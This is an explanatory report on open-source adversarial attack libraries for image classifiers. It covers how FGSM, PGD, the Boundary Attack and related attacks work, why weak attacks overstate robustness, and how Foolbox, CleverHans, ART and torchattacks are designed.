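# Open-source adversarial attack libraries and reproducible robustness evaluation

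## What an adversarial attack measures and why its code matters

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take a picture's pixel values and give the picture one label from a fixed set. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that a change people can hardly see can make such a network mislabel a picture, and that the same change can fool a second network trained on different data. An attack is an algorithm that searches for such changes. Researchers share attacks in open-source libraries. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, listed Foolbox, CleverHans, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) and torchattacks as the four most used in Python. To measure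 a model's robustness, a researcher runs an attack on it, counts how often the model still gives the right label, and publishes the count.

Random testing is unlikely to find rare failures. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*). An attack looks for failures deliberately, usually with full knowledge of the model's parameters, so the published result depends on how well the attack searches as well as on the model.

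### The budget and the scores

An attacker who may change a picture without limit can replace it with a picture of something else, so evaluators set a perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), which is the largest change the attack may make. A norm measures the size of the change. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the common L-infinity budget is 8/255 for pixel values between 0 and 1, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it is 0.3.

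Real attackers do not keep their changes to an input within a norm bound, and Carlini and colleagues call the norm-bounded setting highly limited. They defend using it because it makes robustness claims precise enough to refute, and because a model that fails in it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

An evaluation produces two scores. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still labels correctly under attack. Attack success rate is the share of attacked images for which the attack finds an adversarial example. Reports of attack success rate need to state the denominator, since researchers differ on which images to count. Many attack only the images that the model already labels correctly, while others, as Carlini and colleagues note, count any change of label as a success, even if the model's first label was wrong.

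### The attack as an optimisation problem

Most attacks in the libraries try to solve one problem for each image:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon\quad\text{and}\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^d$$

Here $x$ is the original image, a list of $d$ pixel values between 0 and 1, and $y$ is its true label. The change to the image is $\delta$, the model is $f$, and $p$ specifies the norm (∞ or 2). The loss $L$ grows as the model becomes less confident in the true label. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to $y$. The first condition keeps the change within the budget, and the second keeps the result a valid image, with every pixel between 0 and 1.

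An attacker wants to change the model's label, but a label either changes or does not, so it gives a search algorithm no gradient to follow. The algorithm uses a loss as a substitute because it has a gradient. A search can raise the loss a good deal without ever reaching a wrong label, and the choice of loss affects how often that happens.

An attack of this form is a fixed-budget attack. A minimum-norm attack instead looks for the smallest $\delta$ that makes the model err, and returns the size of that $\delta$ as a distance for each image. The distances for a whole test set give robust accuracy at every budget ε, because it is the fraction of images whose distance exceeds ε.

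### From one gradient step to PGD

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a simple attack and explained why it works. A linear model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the products. Random noise of size ε in every pixel mostly cancels out in the sum. But if each pixel moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the changes add up. With $n$ pixels whose weights have average magnitude $m$, the output grows by $\epsilon m n$. At ε = 0.007, which is about one brightness step and too small to see, the output for an input of 150,000 numbers shifts by roughly a thousand times the average weight.

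Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same trick to succeed. In a network the gradient of the loss takes the place of the weights. It is the list of slopes, one for each pixel, that give the change in the loss for a small increase in that pixel. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x+\epsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\big)$$

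The sign function replaces each non-zero slope with +1 or −1, so the attack changes the corresponding pixel by exactly ε, the most the L-infinity budget allows. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, the attack produced error rates of 99.9% on a simple linear classifier and 89.4% on a deeper maxout network.

For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, FGSM finds the worst change that the budget allows. For a deep network, it only approximates that change, because the gradient may be different a short distance from $x$. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argued for projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. The user supplies the budget ε, a step size α and a number of steps $T$. For the L-infinity norm, the attack runs as follows.

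1. Pick a random starting point $x^0$ within ε of the original image $x$, and clip it to the range from 0 to 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point, $g=\nabla_x L(f(x^t),y)$.
3. Move every pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss: $z=x^t+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}(g)$.
4. Project $z$ back into the allowed region. Any pixel further than ε from its original value returns to the edge of that interval, and any pixel outside 0 to 1 returns to 0 or 1. The result is $x^{t+1}$.
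5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until $T$ steps are done, then run the model on the final image and compare its label with $y$.

A restart is a fresh run from another random starting point, and the attack succeeds on an image if any run succeeds. For the L2 norm, each step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the whole change to length ε if it is longer. FGSM is PGD with a single step of size ε and no random start.

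Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that PGD searches well. For several images, they started it from 100,000 random points each, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, but this did not hold in general. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced failures of PGD to its fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss, both of which are settings chosen when writing or running the code.

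### Why a failed attack proves little

If an attack returns an image that lies within the budget and the pixel range, and the model mislabels it, anyone can confirm the error by running the model once on that image, even if the attack was crude or its code was full of bugs. But when an attack finds nothing, its output is the same whether no allowed change fools the model or the search missed one that does.

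Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because a defence is effective only if no attack can get past it, and nobody can run every attack. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) formalise this in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. The model's true adversarial risk, $R$, is its average loss when every input receives the worst allowed change, and $\hat R$ is the average loss that one particular attack achieves. No attack can do more damage than the worst case, so $\hat R\le R$. They call the gap $R-\hat R$ the model's obscurity to that attack. Unlike the sampling error in an ordinary test score, which can go in either direction and shrinks as the test set grows, this gap can only make the model look more robust than it is, and more test images do not shrink it.

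A measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy. Suppose a model labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly before any attack, and an attack finds adversarial examples for 450 of those 900. The model still labels the other 450 correctly, so its robust accuracy on these images is at most 45%. The true figure could be anywhere from zero to 45%. If a second attack breaks 60 of the remaining 450, the bound falls to 39%, and no later experiment can raise it. The first attack's success rate is 450 out of 900, or 50%. Counting the 100 original mistakes as successes and dividing by all 1,000 images would give 55% for the same run.

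In practice, the bound depends on how thorough the search is. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model on adversarial examples generated with PGD, a defence known as adversarial training. The model labelled 87.3% of the unaltered test images correctly. At an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the same model's accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps, and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. Reporting only the FGSM result would have overstated the model's accuracy under attack by more than ten points.

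Sometimes simple reasoning exposes a weak attack. At an L-infinity budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, so no classifier can beat guessing. Mądry and colleagues pointed to an earlier paper that tested only with FGSM and reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7. That accuracy is impossible, so the attack must have missed adversarial examples. This reasoning can't expose a weak attack at the small budgets researchers normally use. *Adversarial Frontiers*, a 2026 paper on attack ensembles, credits Carlini and colleagues with the warning that testing at a single budget can make a failed attack look like genuine robustness.

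Weak attacks can also rank models in the wrong order. PixelDefend, a defence that cleans up an image before classifying it, scored 75% on CIFAR-10 under the kind of evaluation originally used for it, against 47% for adversarial training. Uesato and colleagues attacked both with a gradient-free method, which estimates slopes by querying the model at nearby points. PixelDefend dropped below 10%, while the bound for adversarial training stayed at about 47%.

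Only a mathematical proof can give a lower bound on robust accuracy. For a few networks, mostly ones designed for the purpose, researchers can prove that no allowed change will alter the label of a given image, and the share of such images is the lower bound. Croce and Hein report an MNIST model with a proven lower bound of 93.32%. Their attacks reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, which leaves 64 of the 10,000 test images in doubt. For most models no useful proof is available, so readers have only the upper bound from the attack.

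### The case for reference implementations

A weak attack can make a model's robustness score too high, so scores from different attack code are hard to compare. The *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri et al., 2018) bases its case for a shared library on this problem. Suppose one group reports 60% robust accuracy with its own PGD code and another reports 50% with theirs. The first model may be more robust, or the first group may have written a weaker attack. If both groups use the same reference implementation and state their settings, differences in attack code can no longer explain the gap.

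A published formula is a poor substitute for shared code. For example, the FGSM equation in their own report omits the sign function. A programmer who followed it literally would add ε times the raw gradient. Because gradient entries are often far smaller than 1, the attack would leave most of its budget unused. The code would run without crashing, but the robust accuracy would come out too high.

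However, Papernot and colleagues claimed more than this argument supports when they promised that anyone who tests a model with CleverHans can trust a high score to mean real robustness. A correct, standard attack can still fail against a particular model, for instance because of gradient masking, where the model's gradients are useless to the search although adversarial examples exist. Five of the report's contributors, including Papernot, Carlini and Goodfellow, also signed the 2019 guidelines, which take the opposite position that existing attacks with default settings are not sufficient, because they were tuned and tested only on older defences. Shared code makes two scores comparable with respect to the attack, but either score may still be far from the model's true robustness.

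Sharing an attack's code does not guarantee that the code implements the attack well. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) tests 102 attacks on nine networks and scores each by how close it comes to the best result any attack achieved. On CIFAR-10, the same attack scored 90.9% in the library AdvLib and 26% in ART. This gap strongly supports Papernot and colleagues' view that implementations differ enough to spoil a comparison. But ART is itself a widely used shared library. Two groups who both took the attack from it would have had comparable scores, but both models would have looked more robust than they were.

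## How Foolbox and EagerPy run one attack in several frameworks

Two groups can share a reference attack only if its code runs on both of their models. Researchers build neural networks in deep-learning frameworks, software packages such as PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX that store numbers in multi-dimensional arrays called tensors, do the arithmetic on a graphics processor (GPU) and compute gradients automatically. Each framework has its own tensors and commands, so an attack written for PyTorch will not run on a TensorFlow model. Foolbox, a Python library from Matthias Bethge's lab at the University of Tübingen, was the second attack library, after CleverHans, and the first to work with several frameworks.

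### The first version and its NumPy interface

Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017) gave two reasons for writing Foolbox. The code for most known attacks was either unavailable or worked in only one framework, and implementations of the same attack differed in so many details that nobody could compare their results directly. Their library included more than 15 attacks and interfaces to six frameworks.

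Foolbox splits an attack into parts. The model takes an image and returns scores. A criterion defines what counts as an error, such as any wrong label or a specific wrong label that the attacker chooses. A distance measures the size of the change to the image. The attack algorithm uses these parts and doesn't call the framework directly. In the first version, only the model part contained framework-specific code, and it passed predictions and gradients to the attack as arrays in NumPy, the usual Python library for numerical arrays. To support another framework, a developer had to write one more model interface, and every attack then worked with it.

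Rauber and colleagues defined a model's robustness as the average size of the smallest change that makes it err, so their attacks searched for that change. In this version, FGSM computed the gradient once and then looked for the shortest step along the gradient's signs that produced a wrong label, rather than taking ε from the user. Because any one attack can miss the smallest change, they advised running as many attacks as possible and keeping the smallest change found.

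The NumPy interface made attacks slow. NumPy keeps its arrays in main memory and computes on the CPU, while the model normally runs on a GPU. For each gradient, the framework copied the image to the GPU, ran the model forwards and backwards, and copied the gradient back so that the attack could take its step on the CPU. PGD with 40 steps therefore needed 40 round trips. Early versions also couldn't attack images in batches, although GPUs are good at processing many images at once. Version 2.0.0 added batch support, according to the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Foolbox Native*.

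Other libraries faced the same choice between speed and support for several frameworks. Rauber, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Foolbox Native* that ART adopted the original Foolbox's design and was therefore also slow, while AdverTorch gained speed by supporting only PyTorch.

### EagerPy

In 2017 many frameworks required users to define the whole calculation as a fixed graph before running it. By 2020 both PyTorch and TensorFlow used eager execution, in which each operation runs as soon as the program reaches it. The Tübingen group first tried to use this in *foolbox-native*, a prototype extension to the existing library. They then rewrote all of Foolbox's attacks on top of their own new library, EagerPy, for version 3, released in 2020.

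EagerPy is a translation layer. Rauber, Bethge and Brendel (2020), in *EagerPy*, illustrate it with a function that computes the L2 norm. With the variables renamed, it looks like this:

```python
import eagerpy as ep

def l2_norm(native):
    t = ep.astensor(native)
    length = t.square().sum().sqrt()
    return length.raw
```

Suppose `native` is a PyTorch tensor on a GPU that holds the values 1, 2 and 3. `astensor` detects the framework and wraps the tensor in a `PyTorchTensor` object. This object keeps a reference to the original tensor, so the data stay on the GPU. When the function calls `square`, the `PyTorchTensor` class passes the operation on to PyTorch and wraps the result, and `sum` and `sqrt` work the same way. At the end, `.raw` unwraps the result, and the caller receives 3.7417 as an ordinary PyTorch tensor. If the caller passes a TensorFlow tensor, `astensor` picks the TensorFlow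 class and the rest of the function runs unchanged.

An abstract `Tensor` class fixes the names and meanings of the operations, and EagerPy has one subclass of it for each framework. For `sum` or `log`, the subclass needs little more than a single call to the framework. Gradients are harder because the three frameworks handle them so differently. A PyTorch user marks the input as needing a gradient, clears old gradients, runs the backward pass and then reads the result from an attribute of the input. A TensorFlow user records the calculation on a "gradient tape" and then uses the tape to compute the gradient. A JAX user passes in a function and gets back another function that computes the gradient.

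EagerPy brings JAX's functional style of computing gradients to PyTorch and TensorFlow. A developer writes the loss as a function of the input and passes it to `value_and_grad`, which returns the loss and its gradient together. For the sum of squares at the point (1, 2, 3), it returns 14 and (2, 4, 6). The rest of the loop in an attack such as PGD consists of ordinary tensor operations, so the code doesn't have to refer to a specific framework. EagerPy also wraps NumPy arrays, but NumPy can't compute gradients automatically.

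Methods with the same name could still return different results, so Rauber and colleagues wrote a large set of tests that compare the subclasses with one another. The tests run on every proposed change to the code, and the developers accept only changes that pass. EagerPy also has type annotations, which are notes in the source code that state what kind of value each function takes and returns. Python ignores them while a program runs, but a separate checker, Mypy, can use them beforehand to catch calls that pass the wrong kind of value.

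It is hard to tell from the publications how much faster this made Foolbox. The EagerPy paper claims "virtually no computational overhead" but gives no timings, and the *Foolbox Native* paper gives none either. Foolbox's page on PyPI, the Python package index, describes version 3 as much faster than versions 1 and 2 and refers readers to a comparison in the source repository. A large speed-up is plausible, since the rewrite removed both the copying and the CPU arithmetic. The gain is presumably smaller for very large networks, where the forward and backward passes take most of the time.

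### One call to Foolbox

A PGD evaluation at three budgets takes a few lines in version 3:

```python
import foolbox as fb

fmodel = fb.PyTorchModel(net, bounds=(0, 1),
                         preprocessing=dict(mean=mean, std=std, axis=-3))
attack = fb.attacks.LinfPGD(steps=100)
raw, clipped, success = attack(fmodel, images, labels,
                               epsilons=[2/255, 4/255, 8/255])
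```

The first statement after the import wraps the user's network, `net`. The `bounds` are the smallest and largest allowed pixel values, and the attack keeps its images between them. Many networks expect normalised images, with a mean subtracted from each colour channel and the result divided by a standard deviation. The `preprocessing` argument moves this step inside the wrapper, and `axis` identifies the dimension that holds the colour channels. The attack then works on unnormalised pixel values, in the same units as the budget, and the gradient passes back through the preprocessing. According to Foolbox's *FAQ*, if an adversarial example from Foolbox fails to fool the user's own copy of the model, the most likely cause is a difference in preprocessing.

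The second statement creates the attack, and the last one runs it. Foolbox's developer guide, *Adding Adversarial Attacks*, specifies three return values. The first, `raw`, is a list with one tensor of images for each ε, as the attack produced them. The second, `clipped`, has the same layout, but Foolbox has shrunk any change larger than ε so that every image stays within the budget. The third is a table of true and false values, with a row for each ε and a column for each image, that records whether each returned image is a successful adversarial example.

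The share of false values in a row is the measured robust accuracy at that budget. The share of true values is not the same as the attack success rate among images the model labelled correctly at first. The criterion compares the model's answer with the user's label, so an image mislabelled from the start will normally come out true too. A false value means only that the returned image does not fool the model. PGD returns the point from its last step, even if an earlier point fooled the model.

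The two families of attack use the list of budgets differently. A fixed-budget attack such as PGD inherits from a class called `FixedEpsilonAttack` and runs from scratch for every ε, so three budgets take three times as much computation as one. Because the runs are separate, Foolbox can report success on an image at 4/255 and failure at 8/255, even though the adversarial example found at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255. A careful user would count that image as broken at both. Minimum-norm attacks inherit from `MinimizationAttack` and run only once. Foolbox clips the smallest change they found to each ε and checks whether the model still errs, so an attack that succeeds at one budget also succeeds at every larger one. In the rewrite for version 3, FGSM moved from the minimum-norm family to the fixed-budget one. It searched for the smallest successful step in the first Foolbox and now takes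 one step of size ε, so old and new results under that name measure different things.

### The Boundary Attack

Foolbox also contains attacks that its developers invented. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which needs only the model's final label, not its gradients or class scores. A defence therefore can't stop it by making the gradients useless.

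PGD starts at or near the original image and moves away from it. The Boundary Attack starts far away, at an image the model already mislabels, and moves towards the original.

1. Fill an image with random pixel values, and repeat until the model gives it a label other than the original's.
2. Draw a random change, scale it to a set fraction of the current distance from the original, and adjust it so that the new image lies exactly as far from the original as before. This is a sideways step.
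3. If the model still errs on the new image, move it a small fraction of the way towards the original.
4. If the model errs on the result too, keep it. Otherwise go back to the previous image.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the steps towards the original shrink almost to nothing.

The attack adjusts both step sizes as it runs. Close to the image, the boundary between right and wrong labels should be nearly flat, so a random sideways step from a point on the boundary has about an even chance of landing on either side. If far fewer than half of the sideways steps still produce an error, the boundary curves within the length of a step, and the attack shortens the steps. If half or more still produce an error, it lengthens them. It adjusts the inward steps by their success rate in the same way.

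Brendel and colleagues compared the Boundary Attack with three gradient-based attacks on networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They scored each attack by the median squared L2 distance per pixel value, where smaller is better. On the ImageNet network ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack scored 1.0 × 10⁻⁷. DeepFool, a fast gradient-based attack, did somewhat better at 7.5 × 10⁻⁸, and the Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W), a slower minimum-norm method, did worse at 2.2 × 10⁻⁷. On MNIST, C&W did best by a wide margin. The Boundary Attack's results are good for an attack that uses only predicted labels, although C&W was run at its default settings and might have scored better with other settings.

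The Boundary Attack needs many queries. For one ResNet-50 image, it needed about 1.2 million forward passes on average, compared with 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes for C&W, and 7 forward and 37 backward passes for DeepFool.

Defensive distillation best shows the Boundary Attack's value for evaluation. This training method had seemed to protect networks because it cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%. It pushes the model's probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss vanishes, so FGSM failed on the distilled networks. The Boundary Attack broke them with median squared distances of 4.2 × 10⁻³ on MNIST, against 3.6 × 10⁻³ for an ordinary network, and 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ on CIFAR-10, against 5.6 × 10⁻⁶. Brendel and colleagues called the sizes fairly similar. That is generous for CIFAR-10, where the squared distance more than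 doubled and the perturbation was about 1.5 times as long, but the perturbation was still far too small for distillation to count as protection.

### The Brendel and Bethge attack

Two years later, the lab's *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) proposed an attack that also starts from a distant image the model mislabels and follows the boundary inwards, but uses the gradient to find which way the boundary runs. In Foolbox, it is called the Brendel and Bethge attack.

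The attack needs a function that is zero exactly on the boundary. For an image $z$ with true label $y$, this is

$$\operatorname{adv}(z)=\min_{t\ne y}\big(m_y(z)-m_t(z)\big)$$

where $m_t(z)$ is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to class $t$. The function is positive when the model prefers the true label and negative when it prefers another. Its gradient, $b=\nabla \operatorname{adv}(\tilde x)$, points at right angles to the boundary near the current image $\tilde x$.

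In their experiments Brendel and colleagues took as the starting point the closest image in the data that the model classified differently. They then located the boundary with at most 10 steps of binary search on the line between that image and the original, $x$. From there the attack repeats one small optimisation problem, whose solution is the next step δ:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|x-\tilde x-\delta\|_p\quad\text{subject to}\quad \tilde x+\delta\in[0,1]^d,\quad b^\top\delta=-\operatorname{adv}(\tilde x),\quad \|\delta\|_2^2\le r$$

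The step should bring the image as close to the original as it can, in whichever norm the user has chosen. The first condition keeps the pixels valid. The second puts the new image back on the boundary, provided that the boundary is locally flat. The third limits the length of the step to a "trust region", because the flat approximation holds only nearby. General-purpose solvers were too slow and too unstable for images, so Brendel and colleagues derived special ones for the L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity norms. (L0 counts the changed pixels and L1 adds up the sizes of the changes.)

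The paper prints the second condition without its minus sign. Under its definitions, an image where adv is 0.2 would then move to a point where adv is about 0.4, away from the boundary. The missing sign function in the CleverHans report is the same kind of slip.

PGD and C&W may have to cross regions where a model's gradients carry no information, and they can get stuck there. This attack stays near the boundary, where Brendel and colleagues argue the gradient is more likely to be reliable. It also has only one main setting, the trust region $r$.

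They tested it on 1,000 images for each of six models, five of them defended. To make the comparison fair, they gave every attack five repetitions and up to 96 combinations of settings. On the adversarially trained MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues, its median L2 distance was 1.15, compared with 3.24 for C&W. On an undefended ResNet-50, at an L-infinity budget of 0.0006, it reduced accuracy to 37.0%, compared with 51.0% for PGD. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues, it reduced accuracy by 0.1 percentage points more than PGD, which suggests that PGD had already found most of the adversarial examples within the budget. A variant of PGD did slightly better against one defence when the attack had to produce a chosen label.

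The L2 version usually came close to its final result within 10 to 20 queries, where C&W often needed several hundred. It was also less sensitive to bad settings. A trust region 100 times too large or too small changed its result by less than 15%, while a tenfold error in C&W's settings cut that attack's performance almost in half. With only one run and one setting, however, the new attack performed 15% to 19% worse, about the same drop as for PGD and C&W. Brendel and colleagues built the whole analysis on Foolbox, so the comparison also depends on how good Foolbox's versions of the older attacks were.

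### What the same code does and does not guarantee

Foolbox 3 runs the same attack code on PyTorch and JAX models. This removes a kind of error possible in the older design, where each framework's interface supplied gradients through its own code. For instance, version 2.4.0 fixed an error in the PyTorch gradients that had broken DeepFool on batches of more than one image. Before that fix, a PyTorch model could have looked harder to fool than the same network in TensorFlow.

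EagerPy's tests check that operations such as `sum` agree across frameworks, but an attack can still combine correct operations in the wrong way. AdamPGD, a variant of PGD, is meant to choose its steps with the optimisation method Adam. It was added in Foolbox 3.3.2, but according to the 3.3.3 release notes it "actually didn't use the Adam optimizer". Comparing results across the three frameworks would not have revealed the error, because all three ran the same wrong attack. A type checker would not have caught it either, because an ordinary gradient step has valid types.

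Developers can also introduce bugs when they implement attacks they invented. Foolbox's developers invented the Brendel and Bethge attack, but they fixed errors in their implementation in versions 3.0.2, 3.0.3 and 3.3.0. The release notes give no estimate of how much these errors changed measured robustness.

Developers may also change an attack on purpose when they rewrite it. Foolbox's API documentation calls the current Boundary Attack the reference implementation and lists its differences from the original. It no longer calculates in double precision, it skips an extra check for convergence, and images in the same batch can slightly influence one another. By default it stops after 25,000 steps. If each step tests at most two images, the attack makes up to about 50,000 model calls after finding a starting point, compared with 1.2 million for the 2017 ResNet-50 result. Someone who runs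 the default and finds larger distances than Brendel and colleagues reported may have stopped the attack too early. PGD's default step size is ε/30. The documentation derives this ratio from a step of 0.01 at a budget of 0.3, the usual budget for MNIST, but Foolbox applies it to every dataset unless the user changes it.

In 2017 Rauber and colleagues promised that a change in the third part of Foolbox's version number would never affect benchmark results, and told users comparing two models to match only the first two parts. But the AdamPGD correction came in 3.3.3, and 3.3.1 included a fix, described as serious in the release notes, to an attack that adds salt-and-pepper noise. Two groups could follow this rule by both reporting version 3.3 and still have run different attacks under the name AdamPGD.

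## How CleverHans, ART and torchattacks are built

Foolbox runs a single implementation of each attack in several frameworks. The other three widely used libraries, CleverHans, ART and torchattacks, handle frameworks differently and also differ in how much they cover besides attacks.

### CleverHans

CleverHans began in 2016 as a set of reference implementations. Ian Goodfellow, first author of the FGSM paper, and Nicolas Papernot maintained it in its early years and made about half of the 2,476 commits that Ecosyste.ms counts in its repository. The library is named after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but had only learned to read people's faces for the answer. The project's README compares him to a model that scores very well on familiar test data without understanding the task.

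Early versions of CleverHans required TensorFlow, which at the time used fixed graphs, so an attack was an extension of the model's graph. In version 2.1.0, as Papernot and colleagues describe it, the user wraps the network in a small `Model` class, creates an attack object such as `MadryEtAl` (the library's name for PGD), and calls its `generate` method. This call adds the attack's steps to the graph and returns a tensor that stands for the adversarial examples. The attack runs only when the user evaluates that tensor on actual images.

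Because the attack and the model were in one graph, the attack didn't need the copying between GPU and main memory that slowed the first Foolbox. The design also made adversarial training easy. The user passed the tensor to the library's training function, which minimised the average of the loss on the original images and the loss on the adversarial examples.

Version 2.1.0 had eleven attacks. Four take steps along the gradient: FGSM, PGD, the basic iterative method (BIM) and the momentum iterative method. BIM is PGD without the random start. The momentum method adds part of the earlier gradients to each new step. Four others look for a small change that causes an error: L-BFGS, which Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013, C&W, DeepFool, and the elastic net method, which extends C&W by penalising the L1 norm as well.

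The other three work quite differently:

- The Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA) changes as few pixels as it can to reach a chosen label. For every pixel, it computes how much a small increase would raise the score of the chosen class and lower the total score of the others, and multiplies the two slopes. A pixel that would push either score the wrong way gets zero. The attack raises the best pair of pixels and repeats until the model gives the chosen label or the attack reaches its pixel limit.
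- Feature adversaries make the network's internal representation of an image resemble that of a different image, within an L-infinity budget.
- SPSA is the gradient-free method of Uesato and colleagues.

Nicholas Carlini and Jonathan Uesato both contributed to the library, so it had the help of people who had invented some of its attacks.

When TensorFlow switched to eager execution, the CleverHans developers had to rewrite the library. Before the rewrite, they announced in the README that CleverHans would support JAX, PyTorch and TensorFlow 2 and return to its "initial principle" of reference implementations. Version 4.0.0 followed on 24 July 2021, according to Snyk's package page for *cleverhans*. Each framework now has its own folder of attack code, and the TensorFlow 1 code remains in a separate folder for version 3.1.0.

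CleverHans 4, unlike Foolbox 3, has separate attack code for each framework, so a mistake in an attack can affect only one framework, and two researchers who use the same attack from the same release may run different code. Running the same network in two frameworks could expose such a mistake. The three folders may also hold different attacks, since the developers have prioritized PyTorch. The CleverHans Lab at the University of Toronto now maintains the library, although Ecosyste.ms recorded no commits in the year before its last check.

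### The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox

IBM released the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) in 2018 for researchers comparing attacks and defences and for developers deploying models. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes a library that works with the neural network frameworks TensorFlow, Keras, PyTorch and MXNet. It also works with scikit-learn, XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and GPy, which train conventional models such as decision trees, support vector machines and Gaussian processes. Version 1.0 added conventional models and tabular data mainly for companies, whose data is often in tables, according to IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, a 2020 post on version 1.4.

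To use ART, a researcher first wraps the model in a class written for its framework. ART originally called these classes classifiers and now calls them estimators, because the library also handles tasks such as object detection and speech recognition. An FGSM attack on a PyTorch network looks like this:

```python
from art.estimators.classification import PyTorchClassifier
from art.attacks.evasion import FastGradientMethod

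classifier = PyTorchClassifier(model=net, loss=loss,
                               input_shape=(3, 32, 32), nb_classes=10,
                               clip_values=(0, 1),
                               preprocessing=(mean, std))
attack = FastGradientMethod(estimator=classifier, eps=8/255)
x_adv = attack.generate(x=x, y=y)
```

The `clip_values` and `preprocessing` arguments serve the same purpose as `bounds` and `preprocessing` in Foolbox. Here `x` and `x_adv` are NumPy arrays, although the network is a PyTorch model.

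In ART, the methods a model's wrapper provides determine which attacks the user can run. The basic `Classifier` class only has to return predictions. That is enough for black-box attacks such as the Boundary Attack, which only query the model. A user can wrap a Python function this way. PGD and other white-box attacks need gradients, so they require a class that also has the methods `loss_gradient` and `class_gradient`. A decision tree has no useful gradient, because its output stays constant until an input value crosses a threshold. ART therefore has a separate interface for trees and an attack designed for them.

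The wrapper's methods return NumPy arrays, as in the first version of Foolbox. This slows attacks on neural networks but has little effect on scikit-learn models, which take NumPy arrays anyway. ART's developers have since added faster versions of some attacks. The library's current documentation has a general entry for PGD and separate ones for NumPy, PyTorch and TensorFlow 2. The separate implementations make PGD faster, but a bug in one may not appear in the others.

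ART 1.0.0 included 18 evasion attacks, ART's term for the kind of attack this report covers. The current list has more than 50 entries, some of which are versions of the same attack for different frameworks. It includes the usual small changes to pixels, adversarial patches (printed patterns that an attacker could place in a scene), and attacks on speech recognition.

ART also includes defences. Some, such as adversarial training, change how the model is trained, and others, such as JPEG compression or smoothing, process the input. A user can pass a list of defences to the wrapper, which applies them in order. ART also has detectors, which are meant to recognise adversarial examples from the input or the network's internal activations, and metrics that estimate how large a change a model can withstand. A defence's inclusion in ART doesn't show that it works. For example, the library includes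 PixelDefend, although Uesato and colleagues had already broken it.

ART also covers attacks that don't involve adversarial examples. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the training data, for instance to plant a backdoor, a pattern that later triggers a wrong label. Version 1.0.0 included a filter that searches for poisoned training data by clustering the network's activations. By version 1.4, ART also had attacks that copy a model by querying it (extraction) and attacks that reveal private information about its training data (inference). Most of this code isn't needed to measure robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

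IBM gave ART to the Linux Foundation in 2020. LF AI & Data, the Linux Foundation body that hosts it, accepted it as an incubation project that June and promoted it to graduate level in December 2021, when IBM researcher Beat Buesser led its development. LF AI & Data based the promotion on wide adoption, contributions from several organisations, documented governance and a badge for good open-source practice, none of which measures whether an attack finds the adversarial examples it should.

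### torchattacks

Kim (2020), in *Torchattacks*, presents a much smaller library, which Hoki Kim wrote at Seoul National University. It works only with PyTorch and needs no wrapper around the model. PGD takes two lines:

```python
atk = torchattacks.PGD(model, eps=8/255, alpha=2/255, steps=7)
adv_images = atk(images, labels)
```

Each attack in torchattacks is a short class that inherits from a common `Attack` class. The common class lets the user switch to targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong label, save the results to a file, or convert the images to whole-number pixel values. The `MultiAttack` class combines several attacks.

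Kim requires users to supply images with pixel values between 0 and 1 and a model that returns a single vector of class scores for each image. torchattacks does not undo normalisation, so a user whose network expects normalised images has to add a normalisation layer to the model. Foolbox and ART take the pixel range and the normalisation as arguments to their wrappers. With torchattacks, a reader has to read the model's code to check these settings.

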